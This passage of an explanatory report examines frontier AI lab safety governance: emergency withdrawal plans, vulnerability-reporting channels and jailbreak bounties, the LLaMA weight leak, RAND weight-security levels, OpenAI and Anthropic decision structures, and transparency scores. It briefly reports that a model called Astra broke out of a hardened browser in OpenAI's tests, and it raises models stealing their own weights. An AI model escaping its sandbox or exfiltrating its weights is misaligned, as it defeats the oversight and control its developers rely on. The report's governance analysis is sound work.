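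No leading developer had published a tested plan for quickly withdrawing a widely used model. Anthropic promised to document and test its safety procedures, but the part about restricting access in an extreme emergency applied only to ASL-3 models and above, so it did not cover Claude 2. In such an emergency, the company understandably hoped to add just enough protection to keep serving existing customers, whose products might stop working without the model. Anthropic described a full shutdown in the least detail. A drill would have shown who could order a shutdown outside working hours and how quickly the partners distributing the model would comply. The UK government suggested that companies could prepare for worst-case misuse, but only as one of a list of voluntary practices.

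Developers also had few ways to track harm in products that others built. If a debt collection firm uses a model to write its letters, the developer can see the requests, but it can't see whether the letters frighten people into paying money they don't owe. The developer might not even hold the records, since Anthropic's 30-day rule allowed some customers to keep them in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic planned to contractually require its distribution partners to adopt the same or similar safety measures, but only to address catastrophic risks.

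### Testing the companies' reporting channels

The complaint from India had gone to a support forum, where it apparently had little effect. The White House commitments and the UK guidance both called for a proper way to make such reports. In February 2024, a reviewer acting in a personal capacity tested whether companies had one. The reviewer read their procedures for reporting ordinary security flaws and model vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, leaks of private data and bias, and then sent test reports to see whether the channels worked. The reviewer scored each company out of 20, with separate scores for Google and Google DeepMind.

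| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 20 | Google, Nvidia |
| 18 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| 12 to 16 | Inflection (16), Meta (14), Anthropic (13), Cohere (12), OpenAI (12) |
| 4 to 9 | Salesforce (9), Adobe (6), Amazon (6), IBM (5), Palantir (5), Scale AI (4) |
| 1 | Stability AI |

The average score was about 11. A company could have scored 17, enough for fifth place, just by listing an email address and answering the messages. Companies generally did better on ordinary security flaws, for which they had long-established procedures, than on model vulnerabilities. Even the low scorers were able to publish contact details, since the reviewer easily found a press contact for every company, usually within minutes.

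One reviewer gave these scores at a single point in time, and they mostly measure whether a company could be reached, not whether anyone fixed the problem afterwards. The reviewer also did not score companies on whether they paid for reports, although the White House signatories had promised to reward people who find weaknesses. Google did offer payment for model vulnerabilities. A high score therefore shows only that a company met a minimum standard, but a score of 1 or 4 reflects quite badly on it.

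A much larger survey suggests that the problem extended well beyond the signatories. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Companies generally accepted reports about unauthorised access to data but frequently excluded jailbreaks. There is a practical reason for this exclusion, since a determined user can keep producing jailbreaks and a single fix rarely covers them all. However, it means that a researcher who discovers a dangerous jailbreak has no obvious place to report it.

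An email address is also a poor way to receive serious reports. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended an interface that would let outsiders report a flaw anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduced and fixed it.

### LLaMA and the case for open weights

Meta tried a middle way with LLaMA in February 2023, sending the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Copies then spread by BitTorrent, which has no central server to switch off because users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

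Even perfect security on Meta's own computers would not have prevented the leak, because the company had sent out the model weights itself and depended on every recipient to keep their promise not to share them. Afterward, Meta said it still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with the model still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

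In a letter published by the US Senate (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that LLaMA's spread had been predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered letting them use the model on its own servers, and what it had done to track misuse. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This complaint is weaker than the others, because anyone holding the weights could have trained a refusal away. The harm they could point to after three months was modest. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford's chatbot Alpaca, built on LLaMA, had given incorrect and troubling answers. Stanford took Alpaca offline, but that did not affect the copies of LLaMA.

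The senators took the case for openness seriously. Outsiders with the weights can look for weaknesses that the developer missed and do research that a chat window doesn't allow, such as studying the model's internal workings. Open models also keep a few large companies from controlling the field. Even the fact that nobody can withdraw the weights helps scientists, because they can repeat earlier experiments on the same unchanged model.

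A developer that publishes weights can still take precautions, but most of them are weak. Partnership on AI went through these in its 2024 checklist for open models:

| Precaution | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| Remove harmful material from the training data | Some gets through, and finding it in a huge dataset is expensive |
| Train the model to resist misuse | Users can fine-tune it again |
| Forbid harmful uses in the licence | Usually only the rights holder can enforce it, against people who may be hard to find |
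| Watermark the text | Users can run the model without the watermark |
| Have hosting sites remove models that break their rules | Copies survive elsewhere |

The coalition also noted a suggestion that developers hold open models to a higher standard before release, because they can do so little afterwards. For example, they could fine-tune a model to behave as badly as possible and then evaluate the result. Anthropic's policy had a similar effect. Experts would have to attack an ASL-3 model in any form in which Anthropic planned to release it, including as weights, and Anthropic acknowledged that a model with public weights might be unable to pass.

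Publishing the weights was easy to defend for a model like LLaMA, whose known misuse was minor, but it is much harder to defend for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer that isn't sure which kind of model it has can delay publication, because weights can't be recalled once they are published.

### Which thieves Anthropic planned for

A company that keeps its weights private has to protect them from theft. Anthropic stated which attackers it had in mind at each level:

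| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers that Anthropic aimed to stop | Opportunists, who take what is easy to reach | Hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies |
| Attackers outside that aim | Anyone more determined | States, though theft should cost them a lot, and about ten other groups with state-level resources |
| Examples of protections | Visitor logs, staff training, access according to job, limits on copying the weights | Approval by more than one person, no direct downloads of the weights, decoys to expose intruders, a security red team |

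Anthropic did not think that merely possessing a model like Claude 2 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, so it protected the weights mainly as valuable property. At AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), it accepted that a foreign intelligence service might steal a model's weights. It expected non-state attackers to be the first to benefit from dangerous models and left stronger protection against states to higher levels it had not yet defined.

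Anthropic was honest about this limit, but it was an uncomfortable one. A state that steals a model may guard it well, use it, or pass it to an ally, and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections would not have changed which of these happened.

### How hard the weights are to protect

Anthropic took its security measures from a RAND study that was not yet finished. Sella Nevo, who led the study, was more worried about future models than those of 2023. He told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models could plausibly matter for national security within two years.

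The final version of RAND's report (2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribery, planting a job candidate, and armed break-ins. One tool, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, costs $180. RAND found that most of the 38 methods had already worked against real targets.

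Model weights are valuable to a thief because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, and estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). At that price, a thief could produce 750,000 words for $5, with no monitoring.

Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the system that holds them can slow a theft. Copying one terabyte takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second but about 93 days at a megabit per second, which gives the security team many more chances to notice. RAND included hardware limits of this kind in its fourth security level. Some experts thought they were incredibly useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

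RAND's five levels are cumulative:

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled staff | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | 4 |
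| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Anthropic's ASL-2 corresponds roughly to RAND's SL2, and ASL-3 to SL3 with some extra protection against state attackers. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, but Anthropic did include an insider programme at ASL-2. SL5 would require companies to keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, and some of the equipment needed to serve customers safely did not yet exist. Anthropic later said that nobody could yet meet SL5.

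These levels are informed judgments, and the experts agreed less about stronger attackers. Some believed that SL3 would stop everyone, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that followed RAND's list exactly would therefore still not know how safe it was from a major intelligence service. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, and others said this was unnecessary or unworkable.

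Outsiders knew even less about how well companies protected their model weights, and in 2023 they had to rely on the companies' own statements. Researchers later scored companies on the White House commitments and gave them an average of 17% for weight security. A low score may only mean that a company published little, and companies have good reason to keep details of their defences secret. Anthropic promised outside reviews and a standard security certification, but a general certificate doesn't show whether a spy could copy the weights. An auditor could have checked a company against RAND's security levels in confidence and published only the result.

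### Later changes

Some security measures and release safeguards are no longer purely voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with new rules in California and the European Union.

Developers also started paying for the reports that many had once excluded. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes how Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024, and up to $25,000 in 2025, for each new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of dangerous questions. The second programme was open for only about a week, but Anthropic also announced a public form for reporting such jailbreaks. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that AI tools had dramatically increased the number of bug reports companies receive. Although these tools make it easier to write a good report, companies can more easily miss it among the others.

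The 2023 security plans dealt mainly with people trying to break into a lab's systems. Anthropic had assumed that even simple measures would probably stop an ASL-3 model from stealing its own weights. That assumption is no longer safe for the strongest models, because Astra broke out of a hardened browser in OpenAI's tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes (the sealed environments models run in), network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

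Even if a company's weights are perfectly secure, an attacker can still learn how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identified 44 ways for an attacker to obtain a developer's methods, which are spread across code, documents and employees' knowledge. Limiting how fast data can leave a building does not protect these methods, because an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

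## Who made the decisions inside companies

Even with thresholds, tests and security rules in place, someone still has to decide questions such as whether a result counts as an alarm or whether a safeguard is good enough. OpenAI left these decisions to its chief executive, who had advisers and answered to a board. Anthropic gave its board a bigger role in changing the rules but was vaguer about who made everyday decisions.

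| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who could propose a rating or a safeguard | The Preparedness team | Nobody named |
| Who decided | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose | Usually nobody named |
| Who could overrule the decision | The board | Nobody named, though a board can normally overrule management |
| Who could change the policy | The chief executive, unless the board reversed the change | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
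| Who reported to the board | The Preparedness team, monthly | The Responsible Scaling Officer, quarterly |

### OpenAI's advisers and Anthropic's officer

At OpenAI, the Preparedness team ran the tests and kept the scorecard of risk ratings. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, then weighed the team's evidence. The group's chair sent the case to the chief executive with proposed next steps.

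OpenAI was explicit about how little power this panel had. The chair made the group's final decisions, so the other members could not outvote the chair. The company's leadership appointed all of them, in consultation with the board. The chief executive could also decide without the group, which OpenAI spelled out so that nobody could use the panel to "filibuster". OpenAI did not limit this power to emergencies or to decisions that made a model safer. The power makes sense in an emergency, because waiting for a committee could do harm, but OpenAI already had a fast track for urgent cases.

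Any team could propose a change to the framework by setting out the evidence for and against it. Proposals went through the same process as any other decision, so the person whose choices the framework was supposed to restrict could rewrite it unless the board objected.

Anthropic made one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out its policy. The officer had to report quarterly to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to state any deficiencies explicitly. Anthropic set up the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a growing share of its directors. Anthropic also promised to give the board and the trust its test results promptly and to publish any change to the policy before it took effect.

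Under these terms, the chief executive could not quietly relax a rule. The trust had a right to be consulted about changes but could not block them. Its main power was choosing directors, which is slow compared with a training run.

Anthropic's everyday decisions are harder to trace because the company mostly didn't specify who would make them. The decision to delete a dangerous model involved the chief executive and the head of information security, but the company named nobody to judge whether a test had been too cautious, or whether the experts attacking a model had tried hard enough before it went on sale.

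### A model rated "high" in persuasion

OpenAI illustrated its procedure with a hypothetical case. A newly trained model turns out to be about as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country, which meets OpenAI's definition of high risk for persuasion.

| Step | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Preparedness team raises the model's rating to high in its monthly report and includes the test results | The team's own tests |
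| 2 | The chair of the advisory group accepts the evidence, so OpenAI has to hold back the release and protect the model from thieves such as foreign disinformation groups | One person |
| 3 | The team consults others and proposes safeguards to bring the risk down to medium, and the advisory group agrees | A panel whose chair has the last word |
| 4 | The chief executive accepts the rating and the plan | One person |
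| 5 | The board sees the documents and does not overrule the decision | Directors who would have to step in |
| 6 | The team keeps testing and finds that the safeguards hold the risk at medium | A team judging safeguards it helped to choose |
| 7 | An outside auditor confirms the finding | An auditor who may not exist |
| 8 | OpenAI releases the model | One person, if the usual rule applies |

Everyone in this example agrees with the Preparedness team, so it shows little about what would happen in a dispute. If the chair rejected the evidence at step 2, the chief executive and the board would still have the team's original report, which also went to them. This protected against a chair who tried to hide bad news. If the chief executive rejected the rating at step 4, however, the model would not count as high-risk, and none of the restrictions would apply unless the board overruled the chief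 executive.

OpenAI made step 7 conditional, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". It did not say whether the release would wait if none could be found. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its ratings, but these were not automatic. The advisory group would set how often they took place, and the leadership or the board could request others. The chief executive would make the decision about an audit, and the board could overrule it.

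### The three lines of defence

Many large companies divide these duties among "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could adopt this model. The first line is the operating teams, who build the product and manage its risks. In a research lab, responsibility for those risks falls first to project leaders and ultimately to an executive such as the chief scientist. The second line is the risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, who advise the operating teams and challenge their decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the work of both groups and report to the board, independently of management.

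Internal audit matters because most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An internal auditor who reports to the board gives directors another source of information. Schuett thought outside auditors could supplement internal audit but not replace it, since they may lack context, they see the company only at one point in time, and companies are reluctant to show them sensitive research.

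The advisory group and the Preparedness team gave OpenAI a recognisable form of risk oversight. The team also ran the tests and helped to design the safeguards, so it was partly checking its own work. Schuett advised against giving oversight duties to technical safety teams, because they rarely think of themselves as risk managers. This objection is weaker for a team whose whole purpose was to assess catastrophic risk. The bigger gap was that the framework had no counterpart to internal audit. The monthly report to the board filled some of this gap, but the people who wrote it worked for the chief executive.

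Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reported directly to the board, as an internal auditor would. But the officer was also responsible for carrying out the policy, so reporting a deficiency might mean admitting their own failure. The trust, which was outside management, received the same report and would have depended on it much as the directors did.

The experts surveyed in 2023 generally supported both risk officers and internal audit, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the full scheme reduces risk. The closest evidence was about internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers in audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers in other units. Critics argue that risk managers see only what the operating teams choose to show them, and that when several groups share responsibility,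 each may leave a problem to the others. Schuett accepted that these were real shortcomings but thought they depended largely on how a company set up the scheme.

Even without strong evidence from banking, there is a case for internal audit at an AI company whose board cannot easily find out what management has done. OpenAI's directors appear to have been in that position.

### The joint deployment safety board

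OpenAI shared an earlier safety body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft, which described it in a paper for the Bletchley summit (Microsoft, 2023). The two companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff gave the board documents on the risks they had found and the tests they had done. The companies used this process for several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft separately reviewed the finished product.

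According to AIChief, a former OpenAI employee named Campbell testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the joint board evaluated it. She was giving evidence in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, had brought over the company's change from a non-profit to a for-profit business. In this account, the model posed no significant risk, but Campbell was concerned about the precedent and wanted processes that "we know are being followed reliably". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023.

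Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, described a similar episode. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Musk's lawyer made a broader claim, apparently about the same model. He contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reports. He asked an expert on non-profit governance to assume this was true, and the expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct.

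These claims do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The joint board existed and reviewed GPT-4 | Microsoft's published account |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it | A former employee's testimony |
| Altman wrongly said that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the board | Murati's sworn testimony about what he told her |
| Altman released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review | A contention by the opposing side's lawyer |

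A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's conversion into a business, so the verdict does not settle what happened to either model. Murati now runs another AI company, and Musk owns a competitor.

If Campbell's account is right, nobody was hurt and the model would probably have passed. The episode is still a bad sign for the procedure, because the joint board seems to have had no way to stop a launch that went ahead without it.

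### OpenAI's board crisis

When OpenAI's directors fired Altman, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not publicly accuse him of breaking a safety rule, and the dismissal was not simply a dispute over safety. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati complained that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

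Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The directors had made Murati interim chief executive, but she quickly began trying to bring Altman back, and they replaced her. She later said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. Altman returned under a reshaped board, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats, as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial.

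Schuett had written that a board can influence management, for example by replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety. OpenAI's directors had the power to replace their chief executive and used it, but they could not make the staff stay, and Microsoft offered the staff jobs. An AI company depends heavily on a few hundred people with rare skills, so directors who vote to remove a chief executive can still lose control of the company if nearly all of those people side with the chief executive.

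OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework a month later. The framework let the board reverse the chief executive's decisions, which added little to what a board could already do. A more useful provision required that directors receive the relevant documents without having to ask for them. This would help a board that had trouble getting candid information, although OpenAI did not present it as a response to the crisis.

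A board could probably still enforce a smaller decision, such as holding one model back for two months, because few employees would resign over it. But an OpenAI director who opposed Altman after November 2023 knew that most of the directors who had voted to remove him that month had lost their seats.

### Commercial pressure and changes to the rules

OpenAI asked the advisory group to recommend safeguards that were as targeted and undisruptive as possible without compromising safety. It also planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how well its emergency responses would withstand pressure from its business and culture. The plan acknowledged these pressures, but drills could not remove them, and the executive responsible for the company's revenue also made the final decision on risk.

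Later evidence of pressure is suggestive but not conclusive. Fortune (2024) linked a series of departures by safety researchers to the question of whether profit was leading OpenAI to take dangerous risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and welcomed rigorous debate. In 2025, the newsletter Obsolete relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. When asked about this, OpenAI pointed to its updated framework. People leave jobs for many reasons, and better tools can speed up testing, so neither report proves that OpenAI knowingly accepted more risk.

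Companies can relieve the pressure more reliably by changing the rules than by breaking them. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, the model in the framework's worked example would no longer have triggered any of the eight steps, so nobody would have had to overrule anyone. Anthropic's process was stricter, but the company still replaced its commitment to pause in 2026. Board approval protects against hasty or secret changes, but much less against changes the directors also want.

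### What became of OpenAI's structure

OpenAI kept the same basic decision-making process but added a board committee at the top. It announced this Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to oversee major releases, according to an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group recommended safeguards, the leadership accepted or rejected them, and the committee oversaw these decisions.

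Outsiders struggled to find out who held the posts. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that the advisory group had been working under a new leader for two months. OpenAI had originally promised to let staff see its reports and decisions, with some redactions, but a former employee told the newsletter that they "could never really tell what we had promised".

The board's independence also remained in doubt. After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, a non-profit foundation controlled the business, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the business's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring, calls this a structural conflict of interest. One of the other two directors is Paul Christiano, who had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies and joined the foundation's board in September 2026. His appointment met a condition in the company's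 agreement with California's attorney general.

OpenAI's safety leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In February, the company hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety and research under a single vice president. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) adds that the head of ethics had left after less than a year, as the company prepared to go public. Putting safety under research may help safety staff learn about problems earlier, but it also creates the weakness that critics of the three lines model found in banks, where risk managers who were too close to the profit-seekers came to share their attitude to risk.

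In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied this. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) first repeated the newspaper's account without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's reply. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

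Both sides agree that senior staff in charge of separate subjects now do the work, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. This matters because the 2023 framework relied on one group to combine all the ratings and warn the board every month. Jain could do that with good reports from the staff below, but the process would then depend on one more person. OpenAI still acted on a warning in early August, about a week after the reported split, when it paused some of its work with Astra.

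### Reporting a breach

Employees who notice a broken commitment need a way to report it to someone other than the manager responsible. Anthropic promised a policy for reporting non-compliance, with anonymous feedback, but only as part of reaching ASL-3. It put the ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025, so it could have gone 20 months without a reporting channel and still complied with the original wording. The delay was odd, since an anonymous reporting system is inexpensive and people are most likely to make mistakes in the first years of a new procedure. OpenAI's 2023 framework let any team propose changes but created no way to report violations.

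In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's handling of the matter had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

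Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A company has to protect some secrets even from its evaluators, and it may be unable to describe a leak without repeating it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed. OpenAI had not said publicly what the three researchers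 had shared, so the remaining safety staff had to guess how much they could safely tell an outside investigator.

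## Disclosure and outside checks

In 2023, developers published long descriptions of risks and safeguards, but outsiders could verify very little in them. An outside investigator can at least question a company's staff, while everyone else has to rely on what the company publishes.

### What developers published and withheld

A model card describes a model's purpose, test results and limits. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4. A safety policy sets out procedures for all of a company's models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the statements that six companies wrote for the UK government.

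A company could be open about a model's dangers without revealing how it made the model. OpenAI's system card described many harmful things that GPT-4 could do. But OpenAI's technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training computation, data or training method, as Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

Companies often say that such information is proprietary, or that publishing it would help competitors or endanger the public. These reasons are stronger for some facts than for others. A description of a training method could help a rival catch up, but disclosing what a company pays its data workers seems unlikely to endanger the public.

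The gaps also make the published test results harder to interpret. A reader who doesn't know what was in the training data can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from that data. Without figures for computing power, outsiders can't check whether a company tested a model as often during training as it promised.

### Having a policy, following it and getting results

Separate evidence is needed to show that a company has a policy, that it follows the policy, and that the policy achieves something. For example, a company's promise that outsiders will test every major model before release doesn't show that the tests took place or that they achieved anything.

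| Question | Evidence needed | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have a policy? | The published text | The promise is in writing |
| Does it follow the policy? | Records, dates and interviews | The testers had the final version of the model, enough time and suitable access |
| Does the policy work? | Less harm than there would otherwise have been | The testers found dangerous flaws, and the company's repairs held up |

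OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-4's autonomy, but not of the version it released. Researchers have mostly scored companies on what they put in writing, but Anthropic, which had the most detailed policy in the autumn of 2023, later admitted to lapses in following it. A company could also follow its policy and still miss a danger because its tests were poor, or manage its risks well without publishing anything.

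### Scores against the UK list

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the six companies' safety policies with the UK government's 42 practices within days of their publication in October 2023. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge hosted the review. Its 15 scorers included academics, forecasters, regulation experts and specialists in language model security. They gave a company 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for maybe meeting it and 0 for not meeting it, for a maximum of 84.

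| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Auditing its training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Its scaling policy was not yet public |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | It relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Its scaling policy was not yet public |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting on models and sharing information |
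| Meta | 48% | F | Securing weights and preventing misuse |

Each point was worth about 1.2 percentage points, so OpenAI was only one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Vague answers earned half credit, so a company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would have scored 50%, slightly more than Meta.

No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data and sharing information from its own data audits. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse either, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly. None did particularly well at sharing information with governments. All six met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers thought might mean the government had worded that practice too broadly.

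These percentages show how closely a company's written answers matched a list of practices, not how safe its models were. Every practice counted equally, so a company earned as much for doing some safety research as it would have for being able to withdraw a dangerous model. Better drafting could also raise a score. Anthropic lost points for leaving out its training data, apparently because it thought the questions about input data covered only its users' data. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework less than two months later, which would have improved its score without making GPT-4 any safer.

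Meta's low score has a more substantial cause, its practice of publishing model weights. The resulting loss of control lowers the score, while the benefits to outside researchers raise it only a little.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues were open about these limits. They called their work a rapid review, invited criticism and published the spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores. The review is most useful as a list of what companies left out. If the government specifically asked about a plan for withdrawing a model and a company didn't mention one, the company probably didn't have a good plan.

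### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Also in October 2023, Bommasani and colleagues measured how much ten developers disclosed about their flagship models. Their index had 100 indicators, each worth one point: 32 on the resources used to build the model, 33 on the model itself, and 35 on its distribution and use. The researchers sent each company its draft scores. All ten replied, and eight contested some of their scores.

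Meta scored highest with 54 points and Amazon lowest with 12, and the average was 37. At least one company satisfied each of 82 indicators, so a developer that matched the best existing practice on every indicator would have scored 82. Most of the secrecy was therefore a choice, since another company had published the same kind of information.

| Most transparent areas | Average | Least transparent areas | Average |
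|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 63% | Effects on users and society | 11% |
| Capabilities | 62% | Computing power | 17% |
| Distribution | 59% | Data workers | 17% |
| Access to the model | 57% | Training data | 20% |
| Training methods | 48% | Risks | 24% |

The disclosure gap that matters most for risk management is between what companies say about capabilities and what they say about risks. Companies have a commercial reason to describe what a model does well, and much less reason to show where it fails. Only two of the ten companies demonstrated their model's limitations. Disclosure scores for safeguards averaged 26%, and no company published an assessment of its safeguards that was carried out by a third party or reproducible by one, so readers could not tell from the published material whether the safeguards worked.

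Neither the index nor the UK review measures safety. A company could get a point on the index for disclosing a risk it had done nothing about. Disclosure does make other checks possible, but in 2023 the companies disclosed very little about computing power and data for outsiders to check.

The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the next edition, published in December 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers left only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the averages don't show that companies were slightly more open in 2025 than in 2023.

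Other evidence suggests that companies did become less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, which may explain part of the drop. However, AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta and OpenAI had ranked highest among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, but by 2025 they ranked lowest.

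All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, publishing rankings can improve the worst disclosures without improving typical ones much.

### How companies kept their White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The companies were the 15 signatories from 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

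OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was about 53%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its business better.

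Weight security had the lowest average, at 17%. A company could earn points for describing its security practices, having a programme to detect insider threats and limiting access to staff who needed it. No company earned all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two, and eleven companies scored zero.

The 11 companies that got a zero may still have protected their weights. Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it got the same score as one with no security. The companies had promised to publish reports only under the sixth commitment, and some secrecy about security is reasonable. Some of the 11 also did little model development, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues reply that each of the three points had been earned by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without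 helping an attacker.

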